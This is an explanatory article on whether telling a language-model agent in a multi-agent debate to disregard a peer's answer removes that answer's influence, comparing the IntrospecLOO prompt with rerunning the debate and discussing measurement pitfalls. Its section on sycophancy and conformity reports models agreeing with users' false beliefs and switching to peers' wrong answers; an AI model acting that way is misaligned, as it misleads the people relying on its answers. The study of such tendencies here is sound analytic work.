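# Does Telling a Language Model to Ignore Another Agent's Answer Remove That Answer's Influence?

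## Why would anyone ask a model to ignore another agent's answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers sometimes run several of these models on one task and let them read each other's work. Each model is called an agent, and the other agents are its peers. A developer may want to know what an agent would have answered without seeing a particular peer's message. The easy way to find out is to tell the agent to disregard that message and answer again. This works only if the agent can answer as though it had never read the message.

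*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example of such a group at work. Three copies of ChatGPT get a multiple-choice question about the sum of the numbers on a cube's faces. Each face has a positive integer on it, each corner has the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corners add up to 1001. Agent 1 picks A (18), Agent 2 picks C (1001) and Agent 3 picks D (31). Each agent then reads what the other two wrote, and all three pick D. This is correct because the corner total equals the product of the sums of the three pairs of opposite faces. Since 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, those sums are 7, 11 and 13, which add up to 31.

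Du and colleagues stopped there. Suppose a developer then told Agent 1 to disregard Agent 3's response and answer again. If Agent 1 went back to A, that would probably mean Agent 3 had supplied the right answer. If Agent 1 stayed with D, the developer couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it had solved the problem on a second look or was still repeating what it had read.

### What the instruction changes

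A model's context is all the text available to it when it generates output: the developer's standing instructions, the question, the peers' messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

A disregard instruction is a prompt telling the model to answer again while ignoring what a named peer said. It adds a sentence to the end of the context but leaves the peer's message unchanged in the model's input. This differs from deleting the message or rerunning the whole exchange without the peer (leave-one-out).

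Even deleting the peer's answer may not remove its influence, because the model's own earlier replies may still reflect it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) shows a simple case of this in two very small models. Most properties of a prompt, such as its genre and exact wording, became impossible to recover from the text the models went on to write. But after 512 tokens a classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for the other, where guessing gives 50%. The prompt makes the first few words more likely to be in its language, and the model then continues from text already in that language. An agent that has switched to D and written a paragraph defending it is in a similar position, since that paragraph is now part of its context too.

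### Multi-agent debate

The cube exchange is an instance of multi-agent debate. Each agent first answers the question alone. A program then copies the other agents' responses into each agent's context, under a line such as "These are the solutions to the problem from other agents", and asks for an updated response. This can repeat for several rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer becomes the final answer. Agents don't all have to read each other's answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes the group as a network in which linked agents see each other's answers.

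Du and colleagues reported clear gains from debate. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 77% for a single agent, 81% for a majority vote among three agents that never communicated, and 85% for three agents after two rounds of debate. They also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable" and usually converged on one answer.

More recent results are less favorable to debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested three-agent debates with three small open-weight models. In the control, the same agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. Compared with a vote that used equal computing power, debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point in two of the models, and the gain in the third was too small to be sure of. But the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer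 was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than in the control. Agents that read each other's answers therefore influence each other, but not reliably for the better, which gives a developer several reasons to want to remove one agent's influence.

### What people want from it

One reason is to measure how much each agent contributed. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on assigning credit within teams of agents, treats a message's worth as depending on what would have happened otherwise. Developers need these measurements to decide which agents to keep or improve. Some also want to train on them, as in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), where an agent that makes the group's result worse gets a negative score. Rerunning a debate without each agent in turn takes a lot of computation, so *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*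 (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shortcut called IntrospecLOO. It adds one round after the debate, in which each remaining agent is prompted to "rethink this question by disregarding the response from" a named agent.

One of their transcripts shows how hard the outcome can be to interpret. Four agents called Alex, Bob, Chris and David estimate the probability that four white and four black balls come out of a box in alternating colours. The right answer is 1/35, option D. By the end of the debate Bob has settled on D, in a message that credits Alex's solution and rejects David's. After being told to disregard David, Bob switches to A (1/8) and cites Chris, who had picked D in both rounds of debate. Nothing in Bob's earlier message suggests that David had been keeping Bob on the right answer, though the switch makes it look as if he had.

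Bob may have changed its answer just because someone asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider without seeing any peer's answer. The agents changed their answers 37% of the time. The wording of the request also matters. On a set of difficult science questions, a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. Cui and colleagues' prompt contains the word "rethink", so some of the changes that follow it probably have nothing to do with the peer's answer.

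A developer may also want to discount an agent that has proved unreliable. Cui and colleagues mention agents that act adversarially and distort a debate. This use is less demanding than measurement, because the new answer only has to avoid repeating the peer's mistake and need not match what the agent would have said without the peer. Speech systems need a similar skill. *DuplexAct* (2026) tests voice models that listen and talk at the same time. In its "ignore" category, the model overhears background speech or a remark meant for someone else. To pass, it must not reply to that speech, and its later response must not quote, echo or answer it. This test checks only for visible traces, so an agent in a debate could meet the same standard, never mentioning its peer, and still have chosen D because the peer did.

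The remaining use is to get an independent second opinion. Batra and colleagues estimate that three debating agents are worth about one independent opinion, because they share so many errors. If that is right, a user can't count their agreement as three pieces of evidence. Telling an agent to ignore a peer's answer looks like a way to recover some independence while keeping the rest of the discussion. This use depends on the instruction working more than any other does, because a second opinion that repeats the peer's error unnoticed is worse than none, since the user will count the error twice.

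### Sycophancy, conformity and anchoring

A peer can change an agent's answer by being right. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents that had kept their answers when they reconsidered alone switched to a peer's answer in 960 cases. They went from wrong to right in 349 of these cases, from right to wrong in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in the rest. But a peer can also influence an answer in ways unrelated to the quality of its argument, and three of these have established names.

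Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the person or agent it is answering, regardless of who is right. For example, a user writes "I believe the answer is X", and the model agrees even though X is false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites measurements across seven model families, in which models agreed with incorrect beliefs stated this way an average of 63.7% of the time.

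Conformity is a model's tendency to move its answer towards that of its peers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested it with a set-up modelled on Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure in people. Six other agents all gave the same wrong answer, and the tested model answered last. GPT-4o then gave wrong answers to 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own.

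Anchoring occurs when a previously seen value shifts a later estimate towards it. Suppose a model would estimate a river's length at 500 kilometres on its own. If a peer's guess of 900 is in the context, the model might say 650, even while explaining that the peer's guess is too high.

Sycophancy, conformity and anchoring differ in what influences the model. In sycophancy, the influence comes from the party the model is answering, so one user with an opinion is enough. In conformity, it comes from the position of the peers, and the model may be answering someone else, such as a user who has expressed no view. Anchoring doesn't require a speaker, because even a number from an irrelevant source could shift the model's answer. The three can easily occur together, since a peer's message in a debate comes from somebody, takes a position and often contains a number. An instruction that names the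 peer may therefore counter one of these influences and leave another in place. It may even add a new one, if the model takes the instruction as a hint that the user thinks the peer is wrong.

### Two expectations

It is reasonable to expect the instruction to work. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and the instruction is in the context along with the peer's message, so it also affects every token of the new answer. The peer's message is usually labeled with a name, so the instruction can specify exactly what to ignore. Du and colleagues found that small changes in wording altered how much weight agents gave to their peers. A prompt that presented the other answers as "additional advice" led to longer debates than one that asked for a response based on them. They also found it very difficult to persuade an agent to abandon a fact on which many copies of the model already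 agreed, so a peer's answer has little influence to remove on such questions.

Models can also roughly distinguish useful context from useless context. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gave models a triage dilemma and added a sentence about one of the groups. The sentence reported a survey finding either that people preferred to save that group or that the group listened to more jazz. For nearly every model, the relevant sentence shifted choices more than twice as much as the irrelevant one, though the jazz sentence could still have a significant effect. A peer's answer is a harder case because the model has to ignore it even though it is relevant.

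There is also reason to expect some influence to remain, because the peer's message is still in the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that an opinion in the prompt enters the model's processing early and biases the model's later retrieval of an answer. If so, an instruction to ignore the message can counteract its effect, but there is no particular reason to expect the two to cancel exactly.

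Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, offer evidence for both sides. They gave models a secret word, asked for a short story, and had a second model guess which of two stories went with the word, so chance was 50%. When the models weren't asked to keep the word secret, the guesses were right 97 to 100% of the time for four of the five main models. Telling the models not to mention the word or hint at it lowered that figure by 20 to 27 points for three of those four, to 70 to 79%, which is still above chance. For the fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 78% with or without the instruction.

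They then gave a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. Accuracy for Opus fell to 25%, far below chance, because its story resembled the secret word less than an unrelated story did. When the word was "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at high speed. This is overcorrection, in which the word still shapes the story but in the opposite direction.

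A secret word has far more room to influence a story than a choice between four letters. When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes, they found no trace of the secret, largely because several models told the same stock jokes whatever the word was. So the figures do not carry over to debates, but the direction of the error might. If Agent 1 in the cube debate moved off D only because Agent 3 had said D, a developer comparing the two answers would credit Agent 3 with a contribution it may never have made.

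## What would the answer have been without the peer?

To find out whether a disregard instruction worked, a developer has to compare the new answer with another one, most obviously the answer from a reference run in which the peer's message was absent. There are at least three ways to set up such a run, and they can lead to different answers.

### Three ways to leave a peer out

In a hypothetical example, three agents, Ann, Bob and Cy, answer a multiple-choice question. (This Bob is not the one in Cui and colleagues' transcript.) Ann picks B and gives an argument for it. Bob had picked A, but switches to B after reading Ann's message and repeats Ann's argument. Cy reads both messages and also picks B. The developer then tells Cy to disregard Ann's response and answer again.

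One reference run repeats the whole exchange without Ann. Bob never sees Ann's argument, so it may stay with A or reach B on its own, and Cy reads whatever Bob writes this time. Cui and colleagues define leave-one-out this way, removing the agent from the start of the debate.

A method that takes less compute is to delete Ann's message just before Cy's last turn and keep everything else. Cy still reads Bob's case for B and its own earlier reply. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) uses a similar "message rerun" to measure how one message affects the receiving agent's answer while the task and the preceding conversation stay fixed.

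The developer could also delete Ann's message and everything anyone wrote after reading it. That removes Bob's switch to B and Cy's first reply, leaving Cy with the question and Bob's original answer, A.

| What the developer removes | What Cy reads at its last turn | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, from the start | Whatever Bob and Cy wrote in a debate without Ann | How much did Ann's participation change the result? |
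| Ann's message, before the last turn only | Bob's argument for B and Cy's own earlier reply | How much does Ann's message add to everything else Cy has read? |
| Ann's message and all replies to it | Bob's original answer, A | What would Cy conclude from material that Ann had no part in? |

A developer who wants to measure Ann's contribution needs the full rerun. For an independent second opinion, deleting the message and its replies may be enough. Deleting the message alone helps show how a model reacts to a particular text, but it measures Ann's contribution poorly because Bob still makes her argument.

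*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a conversation as a graph, with a line from each message to every later one whose author could see it. The replies to Ann are then all the messages that her messages lead to, directly or through other messages. In a debate where every agent reads every other, that covers everything after the opening answers. Deleting all those replies also removes whatever Bob and Cy worked out for themselves, so Cy's answer might change just because there has been less discussion. A full rerun avoids this by giving Bob and Cy the same number of rounds without Ann.

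The rerun can differ a lot from the original, though. When Cui and colleagues removed David and reran their debate about drawing balls, Bob picked D in the first round of debate, whereas it had picked A in the original. Chris endorsed Alex's calculation, which it hadn't mentioned in the original. One rerun can't show how much of this came from David's absence and how much from chance.

For an agent's first revision, all three methods are equivalent, because nobody has yet written anything in response to the peer. Batra and colleagues took advantage of this by using first-round contexts to test which parts of a peer's message matter. Their "no-peer" version deletes the other agents' responses but keeps the agent's own previous response, which it wrote alone. In later rounds of a debate, the same deletion would keep a response that the peers had already influenced.

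Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide a useful criterion for choosing between these methods in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. They train a pair of models in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver uses it to give the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets when it answers directly from the question. Their proof that this subtraction doesn't bias training assumes that the Solver's reward for answering directly does not depend on what the Thinker wrote in that run. A full rerun without Ann meets this condition, and so does deleting Ann's message along with the replies. Deleting only her message does not, because if her argument persuades Bob, his message makes Cy more likely to pick B in the reference run too, which reduces Ann's measured effect.

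*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compares three ways of deleting a model's own earlier replies: replacing them with a short placeholder, cutting each one to a one-sentence summary, and discarding the whole history. If a developer used these methods on Ann's message, a placeholder would reveal that something was missing, and a summary could easily still contain her answer.

### Direct and relayed influence

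Ann can influence Cy directly, through the message Cy reads, or through text that Bob or Cy itself wrote after reading that message, which is called relayed influence. The disregard instruction applies only to Ann's response, so Cy could follow it, give Ann's message no weight, and still pick B because Bob argues for it. Unless Bob credits Ann, Cy may have no way of knowing where the argument came from.

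Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, used 32 recall votes in Taiwan in 2025 to test how much influence survives when agents pass on their judgments. They showed one agent ten real social media comments, which moved its stance by 0.171 towards the position the comments supported. The agent then passed its judgment down a chain of other agents, and more than half of the shift had disappeared by the third agent. Agents discounted a judgment more heavily when it was further from their own reading of the evidence. When an agent passed on its stance without its reasoning, the next agent largely ignored that stance.

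So relayed influence can be much weaker than direct influence, at least when the readers have their own evidence. But Bob passes both Ann's answer and her argument to Cy, which makes the relay stronger. Batra and colleagues also found that a peer's reasoning influenced the reader more than its answer alone did.

Debates are further complicated because agents hear the same view from several sources. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied networks in which some agents were assigned to persuade the rest, and estimated how far beliefs moved with each exposure to a persuader, either directly or through other agents. Relayed exposure was usually associated with a smaller shift than direct exposure. But with two rival persuaders and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, relayed exposure to one of them was associated with about as large a shift as direct exposure. These are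 correlations, so they don't show what would happen if someone removed a persuader.

Cy's first reply, which is still in the context, can carry Ann's influence too. There is good evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 69% of 48 tasks when its own replies stayed in the context and on 90% when they didn't. For Mistral-7B, a smaller model, the figures were 6% and 35%. When its replies stayed in the context, it tended to keep treating the task as one that needed more information, even though it could have answered. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced models' earlier replies with neutral text and found that this changed later results even when the neutral text was the same length, though the direction and size of the change varied between models and tasks. Neither experiment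 involved a peer, but it seems likely that replies adopting a peer's answer affect later ones too.

This may be why Bob, in Cui and colleagues' transcript, credited Chris with A (1/8), which Chris hadn't picked in either round of debate. Bob's first-round message had attributed 1/8 to Chris and picked A, and Bob may have relied on that message. If so, Chris's answer still had influence after Chris stopped giving it, because Bob had copied it down.

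A developer can't reliably detect relayed influence by looking for Ann's wording in Cy's answer. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, tested a model that plays two roles, a proposer and a verifier, each with private reasoning and public messages. A check for shared four-word sequences reported 84% leakage even when the verifier had no direct access to the proposer's private reasoning. Much of the overlap occurred because two roles solving the same problem write down the same equations.

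Lorup instead replaced the proposer's private reasoning with reasoning from another sample, kept the public message word for word the same, and checked whether the verifier's text became less likely. It did, by more than a small threshold, in 24 to 39% of comparisons, depending on the version of the model. Since the public message hadn't changed, the influence must have come from the numbers the model computed for its words while the private reasoning was in its context. This is one experimental model with an unusual design, but the result suggests that a developer who deletes Ann's message should make the model process the remaining text from scratch, because hiding the message after the model has processed it may not remove its influence. Lorup also recommends reporting direct and indirect influence separately.

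### Measuring what remains

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a developer learns very little from comparing one instructed answer with one reference answer. The developer needs to repeat both runs many times, or read the model's probabilities for each option directly, and then measure the remaining influence as the distance between the two distributions of answers.

Suppose that Cy picks B in 20% of runs without Ann, in 50% with Ann, and in 32% when Ann's message is present but Cy has the instruction to disregard it. For option B, the remaining influence is 32 − 20 = 12 percentage points. The share removed compares the reduction with the whole of the original effect:

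share removed = (with peer − instructed) / (with peer − reference) = (50 − 32) / (50 − 20) = 18/30 = 60%

A share of 100% means Cy picks B exactly as often as it would have without Ann. If the instruction lowered the rate of B picks to 11%, the share would be 130%, which is overcorrection. If it raised the rate to 56%, the share would be −20%, and the instruction would have made things worse.

Looking only at B can miss other changes. For example, without Ann, Cy might pick A 50% of the time, B 20%, C 20% and D 10%. If B gains 12 points under the instruction and they all come from A, then 12 points is a fair summary. But Cy might instead pick A 20% of the time, B 32%, C 38% and D 10%. A common measure of the distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences across all the options, which here is (30 + 12 + 18 + 0) / 2 = 30 points. Some of that might come from the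 request to reconsider rather than from Ann, so the reference run should also ask Cy to answer again.

The share removed also depends on the scale used to measure influence. Batra and colleagues use the log probability of the peer's answer minus the log probability of the reader's previous answer. If those were the only two options, the percentages above would give a share removed of 54% on that scale. Neither figure is more correct, but a developer shouldn't compare shares measured on different scales.

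A more serious problem arises when the peer had little effect to begin with. Suppose Cy picks B 20% of the time without Ann and 22% with Ann, so the denominator is only 2 points. If Cy picks B 21% of the time under the instruction, the share removed is 50%. At 24% it is −100%, and at 17% it is 250%. With 100 runs, chance alone typically moves a percentage of this size by about 4 points, so the same underlying behaviour could easily produce any of these results. In the earlier example, the denominator is 30 points, so a one-point error in the instructed figure changes the share by only about 3 points.

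This can badly distort an average over many questions. If the share is 60% on the first example and −100% on one with a 2-point denominator, the average is −20%, which makes the instruction look as if it backfires. Summing the numerators and denominators before dividing gives (18 − 2) / (30 + 2) = 50%. It is safer to report the remaining influence in percentage points alongside any share, and to omit the share where the peer had almost no effect.

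The share of Ann's influence that the instruction appears to remove also depends on the reference run. Suppose that deleting Ann's message but keeping Bob's argument lowers Cy's rate of picking B from 50% to 35%. Measured against that run, the instruction removed (50 − 32) / (50 − 35) = 120% of Ann's influence, which looks like overcorrection. Measured against the full rerun, it removed 60%. Here, 15 points of Ann's effect are direct and the other 15 are relayed, but the split would probably change if the developer removed Bob's argument first, because Ann and Bob are making the same case.

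### Removing an agent from a larger team

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a general framework for this kind of comparison in *Agents That Matter*. They argue that a developer has to specify three things to say how important an agent is: the score to explain, such as the team's success rate or the number of tokens it uses; the reference state, meaning what the developer changes the agent into; and a set of weights, which determines what the rest of the team looks like when the developer makes the change.

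Write v(S) for the team's average score when the agents in a set S are in their reference states and all the others work normally. The importance of agent i is then

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't already include i, and w(S) is the weight on that set. The result is the average effect of changing agent i. If the change is removal, a useful agent gets a negative number, because the team does worse without it.

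Lu and colleagues consider four reference states. The agent can be truly absent, absent only in a model's estimate of what would happen (introspective removal), running on a different underlying model, or given a better prompt. Each defines a different quantity, so an agent can be essential to the team and yet gain nothing from a better prompt. In this framework, Cui and colleagues' disregard instruction belongs with introspective removal, and it is a good substitute for true absence only if the two give similar scores. Lu and colleagues tested another version of introspective removal, in which a separate model judges what the team would have done, and found that its scores often didn't match those from true absence.

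Removing an agent entirely can stop a team from running, for example if that agent is the coordinator that assigns the work. A common solution is to score such a team as zero, but that score doesn't separate the coordinator's contribution to the answer from the program's need for a coordinator. Replacing the coordinator's underlying model avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which replacement the developer picks.

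Leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ in their weights. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the case in which every other agent works normally. It compares the full team with the team minus one agent, so a team of n agents needs only n + 1 configurations. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's effect over every combination of the other agents. This takes around 2ⁿ configurations, or about a thousand for ten agents. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) lists four conditions, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four. A participant that never makes a difference gets zero, participants with identical effects get equal scores, the scores add up to the total, and scores on separate tasks can be added together.

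Leave-one-out and the Shapley value give different results when agents are redundant. Suppose instead that Bob reaches B independently of Ann, and that B is correct. Cy is right 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with Ann, Bob or both. Removing either Ann or Bob from the full team changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each of them zero, even though together they doubled Cy's accuracy. The Shapley value averages each agent's contribution over the two orders in which they could join. The first to join adds 40 percentage points and the second adds none, so each gets 20.

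The same thing happens with training data. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes two copyright owners with nearly identical material. Their leave-one-out scores are both close to zero because a model trained on either owner's material would do about as well as one trained on both. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified case, leave-one-out gives zero to every example that has a duplicate, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally among the duplicates. Lu and colleagues found the same effect in a team of agents for office tasks, where two agents had the same role and the second added nothing. Leave-one-out gave almost no importance to most of the team, and in some versions of the team its ranking of the agents correlated with the Shapley ranking at only 0.10 to 0.50.

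The Shapley value seems fairer for dividing credit. But under the disregard instruction, Cy should give the answer it would have given without Ann, which is B if Bob would have supplied B anyway. Cy is then right to stay with B after the instruction, and a developer would be mistaken to take this as a sign of Ann's remaining influence. The share removed is undefined in this case, because Ann's presence makes no difference and the denominator is zero.

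Deleting only Ann's message wouldn't show what Cy would have answered without Ann either, because Bob may have copied B from Ann, and Cy would still read Bob's argument for it. Bob's opening answer gives some indication of whether this happened. If Bob picked B before reading Ann's message, it can't have come from Ann. If Bob opened with A, the developer has to rerun the debate without Ann to see whether Bob would have reached B anyway.

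## Does the instruction give the same result as rerunning the debate without the peer?

Cui and colleagues developed IntrospecLOO so that developers could skip the rerun, and they compared its instruction directly with rerunning the debate. The instruction usually moved a team's accuracy in the same direction as the rerun did. But their results suggest that much of this agreement arises because the peer no longer gets a vote, rather than because the other agents ignore it.

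### How the method works and what it costs

The debate first runs as normal, which in Cui and colleagues' experiments means that the agents answer once on their own and then revise their answers twice after reading each other's. To evaluate Agent 1, the developer adds one round in which the other agents receive the disregard instruction. The developer then scores their new answers, takes a majority vote, and compares the accuracy with the original debate's. To evaluate another agent, the developer repeats the extra round with that agent's name in the prompt.

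Cui and colleagues compare the costs by counting tokens. Suppose there are N agents and T rounds, the question is Q tokens long, an average reply is R tokens long, and the new prompt is C tokens long. The cost of evaluating one agent is then

rerun: (N − 1) × [Q + R(N − 2)(T − 1) + RT]

IntrospecLOO: (N − 1) × (C + R)

In the rerun, each of the N − 1 remaining agents reads the question, writes T replies, and reads the replies of the N − 2 others in every round after the first. With four agents, three rounds, a 100-token question, 200-token replies and a 50-token prompt, the rerun uses 4,500 tokens and IntrospecLOO uses 750, one sixth as many.

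But the IntrospecLOO formula counts only the new prompt and the new reply. To disregard one message and still use the others, an agent needs the whole conversation in its context. In this example, that adds 1,900 tokens per agent, for a total of 6,450. The rerun formula also leaves out the earlier conversation, which each round of a debate sends to the model again. With that included, the rerun uses 8,100 tokens, so IntrospecLOO saves about 20% of the tokens instead of 83%.

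IntrospecLOO probably cuts the bill by more than 20%, because the agents write 600 tokens instead of 1,800 and providers usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Many also discount text the model has recently processed. IntrospecLOO is also faster, since it takes one round instead of three, but the advantage is smaller than the formulas imply.

### What the experiments found

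Cui and colleagues ran the strong agents on a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the weak ones on Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model. Both models are now very old. The agents answered 200 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test and 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They also wrote biographies of 100 computer scientists, which GPT-3.5 graded against reference biographies. Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

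The first set of experiments used teams of three, four or five agents, exactly one of them weak, and removed either a strong agent or the weak one. This gave 18 comparisons of the accuracy of the team's majority answer. In 14, accuracy moved in the same direction under the instruction as in the rerun. In two of the other four, the rerun changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Some of the matches were close. For example, removing the weak agent from a three-agent math debate raised accuracy from 76.1% to 81.5% in the rerun and to 81.1% under the instruction.

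Using the instruction also revealed the largest effect on any single agent. In the five-agent MMLU debates, the weak agent's accuracy was 64.4% with all four strong peers, 33.8% in the rerun without one of them, and 29.3% when the prompt told the agent to disregard that peer. A developer who only wants a rough idea of which agents help and which hurt could find the instruction useful.

The second set of experiments used teams of four with different mixes of strong and weak agents. Rerunning the debate without a strong agent changed the majority's accuracy by more than ten points in three cases. The table below shows the changes in accuracy and the share removed, which is the part of the peer's effect that the instruction cancelled. Agent 1 is the strong agent removed. A dash marks rows where the rerun changed accuracy by less than three points.

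| Test and original team | Whose answer | Full debate | Rerun | Instruction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 1 strong and 3 weak | Majority | 56.8 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 40% |
| | Agent 2 (weak) | 47.7 | 31.5 | 46.4 | 8% |
| | Agent 3 (weak) | 49.1 | 32.9 | 45.5 | 22% |
| | Agent 4 (weak) | 48.6 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 13% |
| Math, 2 strong and 2 weak | Majority | 79.7 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 83% |
| | Agent 2 (strong) | 79.7 | 75.7 | 80.2 | −13% |
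| | Agent 3 (weak) | 55.4 | 52.7 | 51.8 | – |
| | Agent 4 (weak) | 58.6 | 46.8 | 53.6 | 42% |
| MMLU, 2 strong and 2 weak | Majority | 59.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 | 103% |
| | Agent 2 (strong) | 61.3 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 302% |
| | Agent 3 (weak) | 31.5 | 30.6 | 29.3 | – |
| | Agent 4 (weak) | 34.2 | 28.8 | 29.7 | 83% |

The majority results look fairly good, with shares of 40%, 83% and 103%. The results for individual agents are much worse.

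### The effect of losing a vote

In the full debate, the majority vote includes Agent 1. Only the remaining agents take part in the extra round, so the vote after it presumably excludes Agent 1. The majority's accuracy can therefore change even if every remaining agent repeats its previous answer.

This probably explains most of the drop in the math debates with one strong agent. The three weak agents averaged 48.5% in the full debate, 46.1% under the instruction, and 32.1% in the rerun without Agent 1. On average, the instruction removed only about 14% of the accuracy they had gained from reading Agent 1's answers.

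The majority vote's score fell 10 points under the instruction, from 56.8% to 46.8%. Three weak agents voting together do about as well as they do individually. Their majority scored 46.8% under the instruction and 32.0% in the rerun, both within a point of their average individual score. Dropping Agent 1's vote from the original debate would probably have given a score of around 48 or 49%, which would account for about 8 of the 10 points without telling the other agents to disregard anything. Cui and colleagues don't report this figure, although it could be calculated from the existing model outputs.

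The weak agents may have been unable to follow the instruction, or they may have relied on copies of Agent 1's work in their own and each other's earlier replies. The accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation.

In the MMLU debates with two strong agents, the majority's accuracy was almost the same under the instruction as in the rerun, but Agent 2 lost 13.6 points under the instruction and 4.5 in the rerun. This difference barely showed in the majority's accuracy, which depended heavily on how many strong agents were voting. With Agent 1 gone, two weak agents could outvote Agent 2, and the majority's accuracy fell close to that of the weak agents in both conditions.

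So IntrospecLOO may give a good estimate of how the team's vote would change without Agent 1, at least in some teams. It is much less reliable for predicting what Agent 2 would have answered without Agent 1.

### Does it matter which peer the prompt names?

Cui and colleagues had no control condition that asked agents to rethink without mentioning a peer. This matters because models often change their answers when merely asked again, as Hao and colleagues found with GPT-4o. In an extreme example from *Statistical scouting finds debate safe but not debate useful cases* (2026), a small Llama model prompted to critique its own answer changed it in all 127 cases where the original vote had been unanimous. The model may have treated the prompt as an order to change its answer.

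The missing control matters for the weak agent whose MMLU accuracy fell from 64.4% to 29.3%. Teams of only Baichuan agents scored about 25% on MMLU. If a request to rethink made this agent rely on its own ability, its accuracy would drop to roughly that level whichever peer the prompt named. Its accuracy also fell to a similar level in the rerun, so the two results could match even if the word "disregarding" had no effect.

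We can partly check this with the published figures. In the first set of experiments, Agent 2 was always strong. In one condition, the prompt told it to disregard Agent 1, which was also strong, and in another, to disregard the weak agent. Both prompts asked it to rethink in the same way, so any general effect of that request should largely cancel when we compare the two conditions.

In the three-agent math debates, Agent 2 scored 78.8% with both peers present. Its score rose by almost the same amount whether it was told to disregard the strong peer (81.1%) or the weak one (81.5%). In the reruns, it scored 75.7% without the strong peer and 83.8% without the weak one, a difference of 8.1 points. With the instruction, the difference was only 0.4 points.

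The instruction did better on the other tests. With three agents writing biographies, Agent 2 scored 5.4 points higher when it disregarded the weak peer than when it disregarded the strong one, compared with 13.5 points in the reruns. Across all nine combinations of test and team size, the difference averaged 2.3 points under the instruction and 5.0 points in the reruns, so the identity of the peer made only about 45% as much difference as it should have.

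This is a rough estimate. Chance could easily move either average by nearly a point, and the estimate covers only one agent in each team. Rethinking might also have different effects depending on which peer the prompt names. Still, the estimate is a better guide than the majority results to whether the instruction works, because it avoids the effect of losing a vote and most of the effect of asking again.

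### Similar averages can hide different answers

Two methods can have the same average accuracy even if their results differ on many questions. In the math debates with two strong and two weak agents, the majority was right 61.3% of the time in the rerun and 64.4% of the time under the instruction. With those averages, the two conditions could differ in correctness on anywhere from 3.1% to 74.3% of the questions. Cui and colleagues don't report how often the individual answers matched.

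One example is their transcript of the ball-drawing problem, from an MMLU debate with two strong and two weak agents. The agent to disregard is David, one of the weak ones. For this type of team, rerunning the debate without the weak agent raised Agent 2's average accuracy from 61.3% to 63.1%, and the instruction to disregard that agent raised it to 63.5%, so the two methods appear to agree closely.

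Agent 2 in the transcript is Bob. Bob had taken D from Alex's calculation that 2 of the 70 possible arrangements alternate. Bob switched to A when the prompt told it to disregard David, but in the rerun without David it again moved to D. Alex stayed with D when given the same instruction.

Cui and colleagues present this transcript as a case study of their method, but the method fails for Bob because the prompt gave Bob no reason to stop using Alex's calculation. The developer also cannot learn what David contributed from a return to Chris's opening answer, A.

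Cui and colleagues also support their method with a Bland–Altman plot, a standard way of comparing two measurements of the same thing. For each result, they subtract the drop in accuracy under the instruction from the drop in the rerun. The "limits of agreement" are the average of these differences plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Since the points lie within these limits, they conclude that the two methods are consistent.

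The conclusion doesn't follow, because the limits are calculated from the same differences they are used to test. About 95% of points fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average if they follow a normal distribution, and at least 74% do under any distribution. If the instruction gave much worse estimates, the limits would widen and most of the points would still lie inside them.

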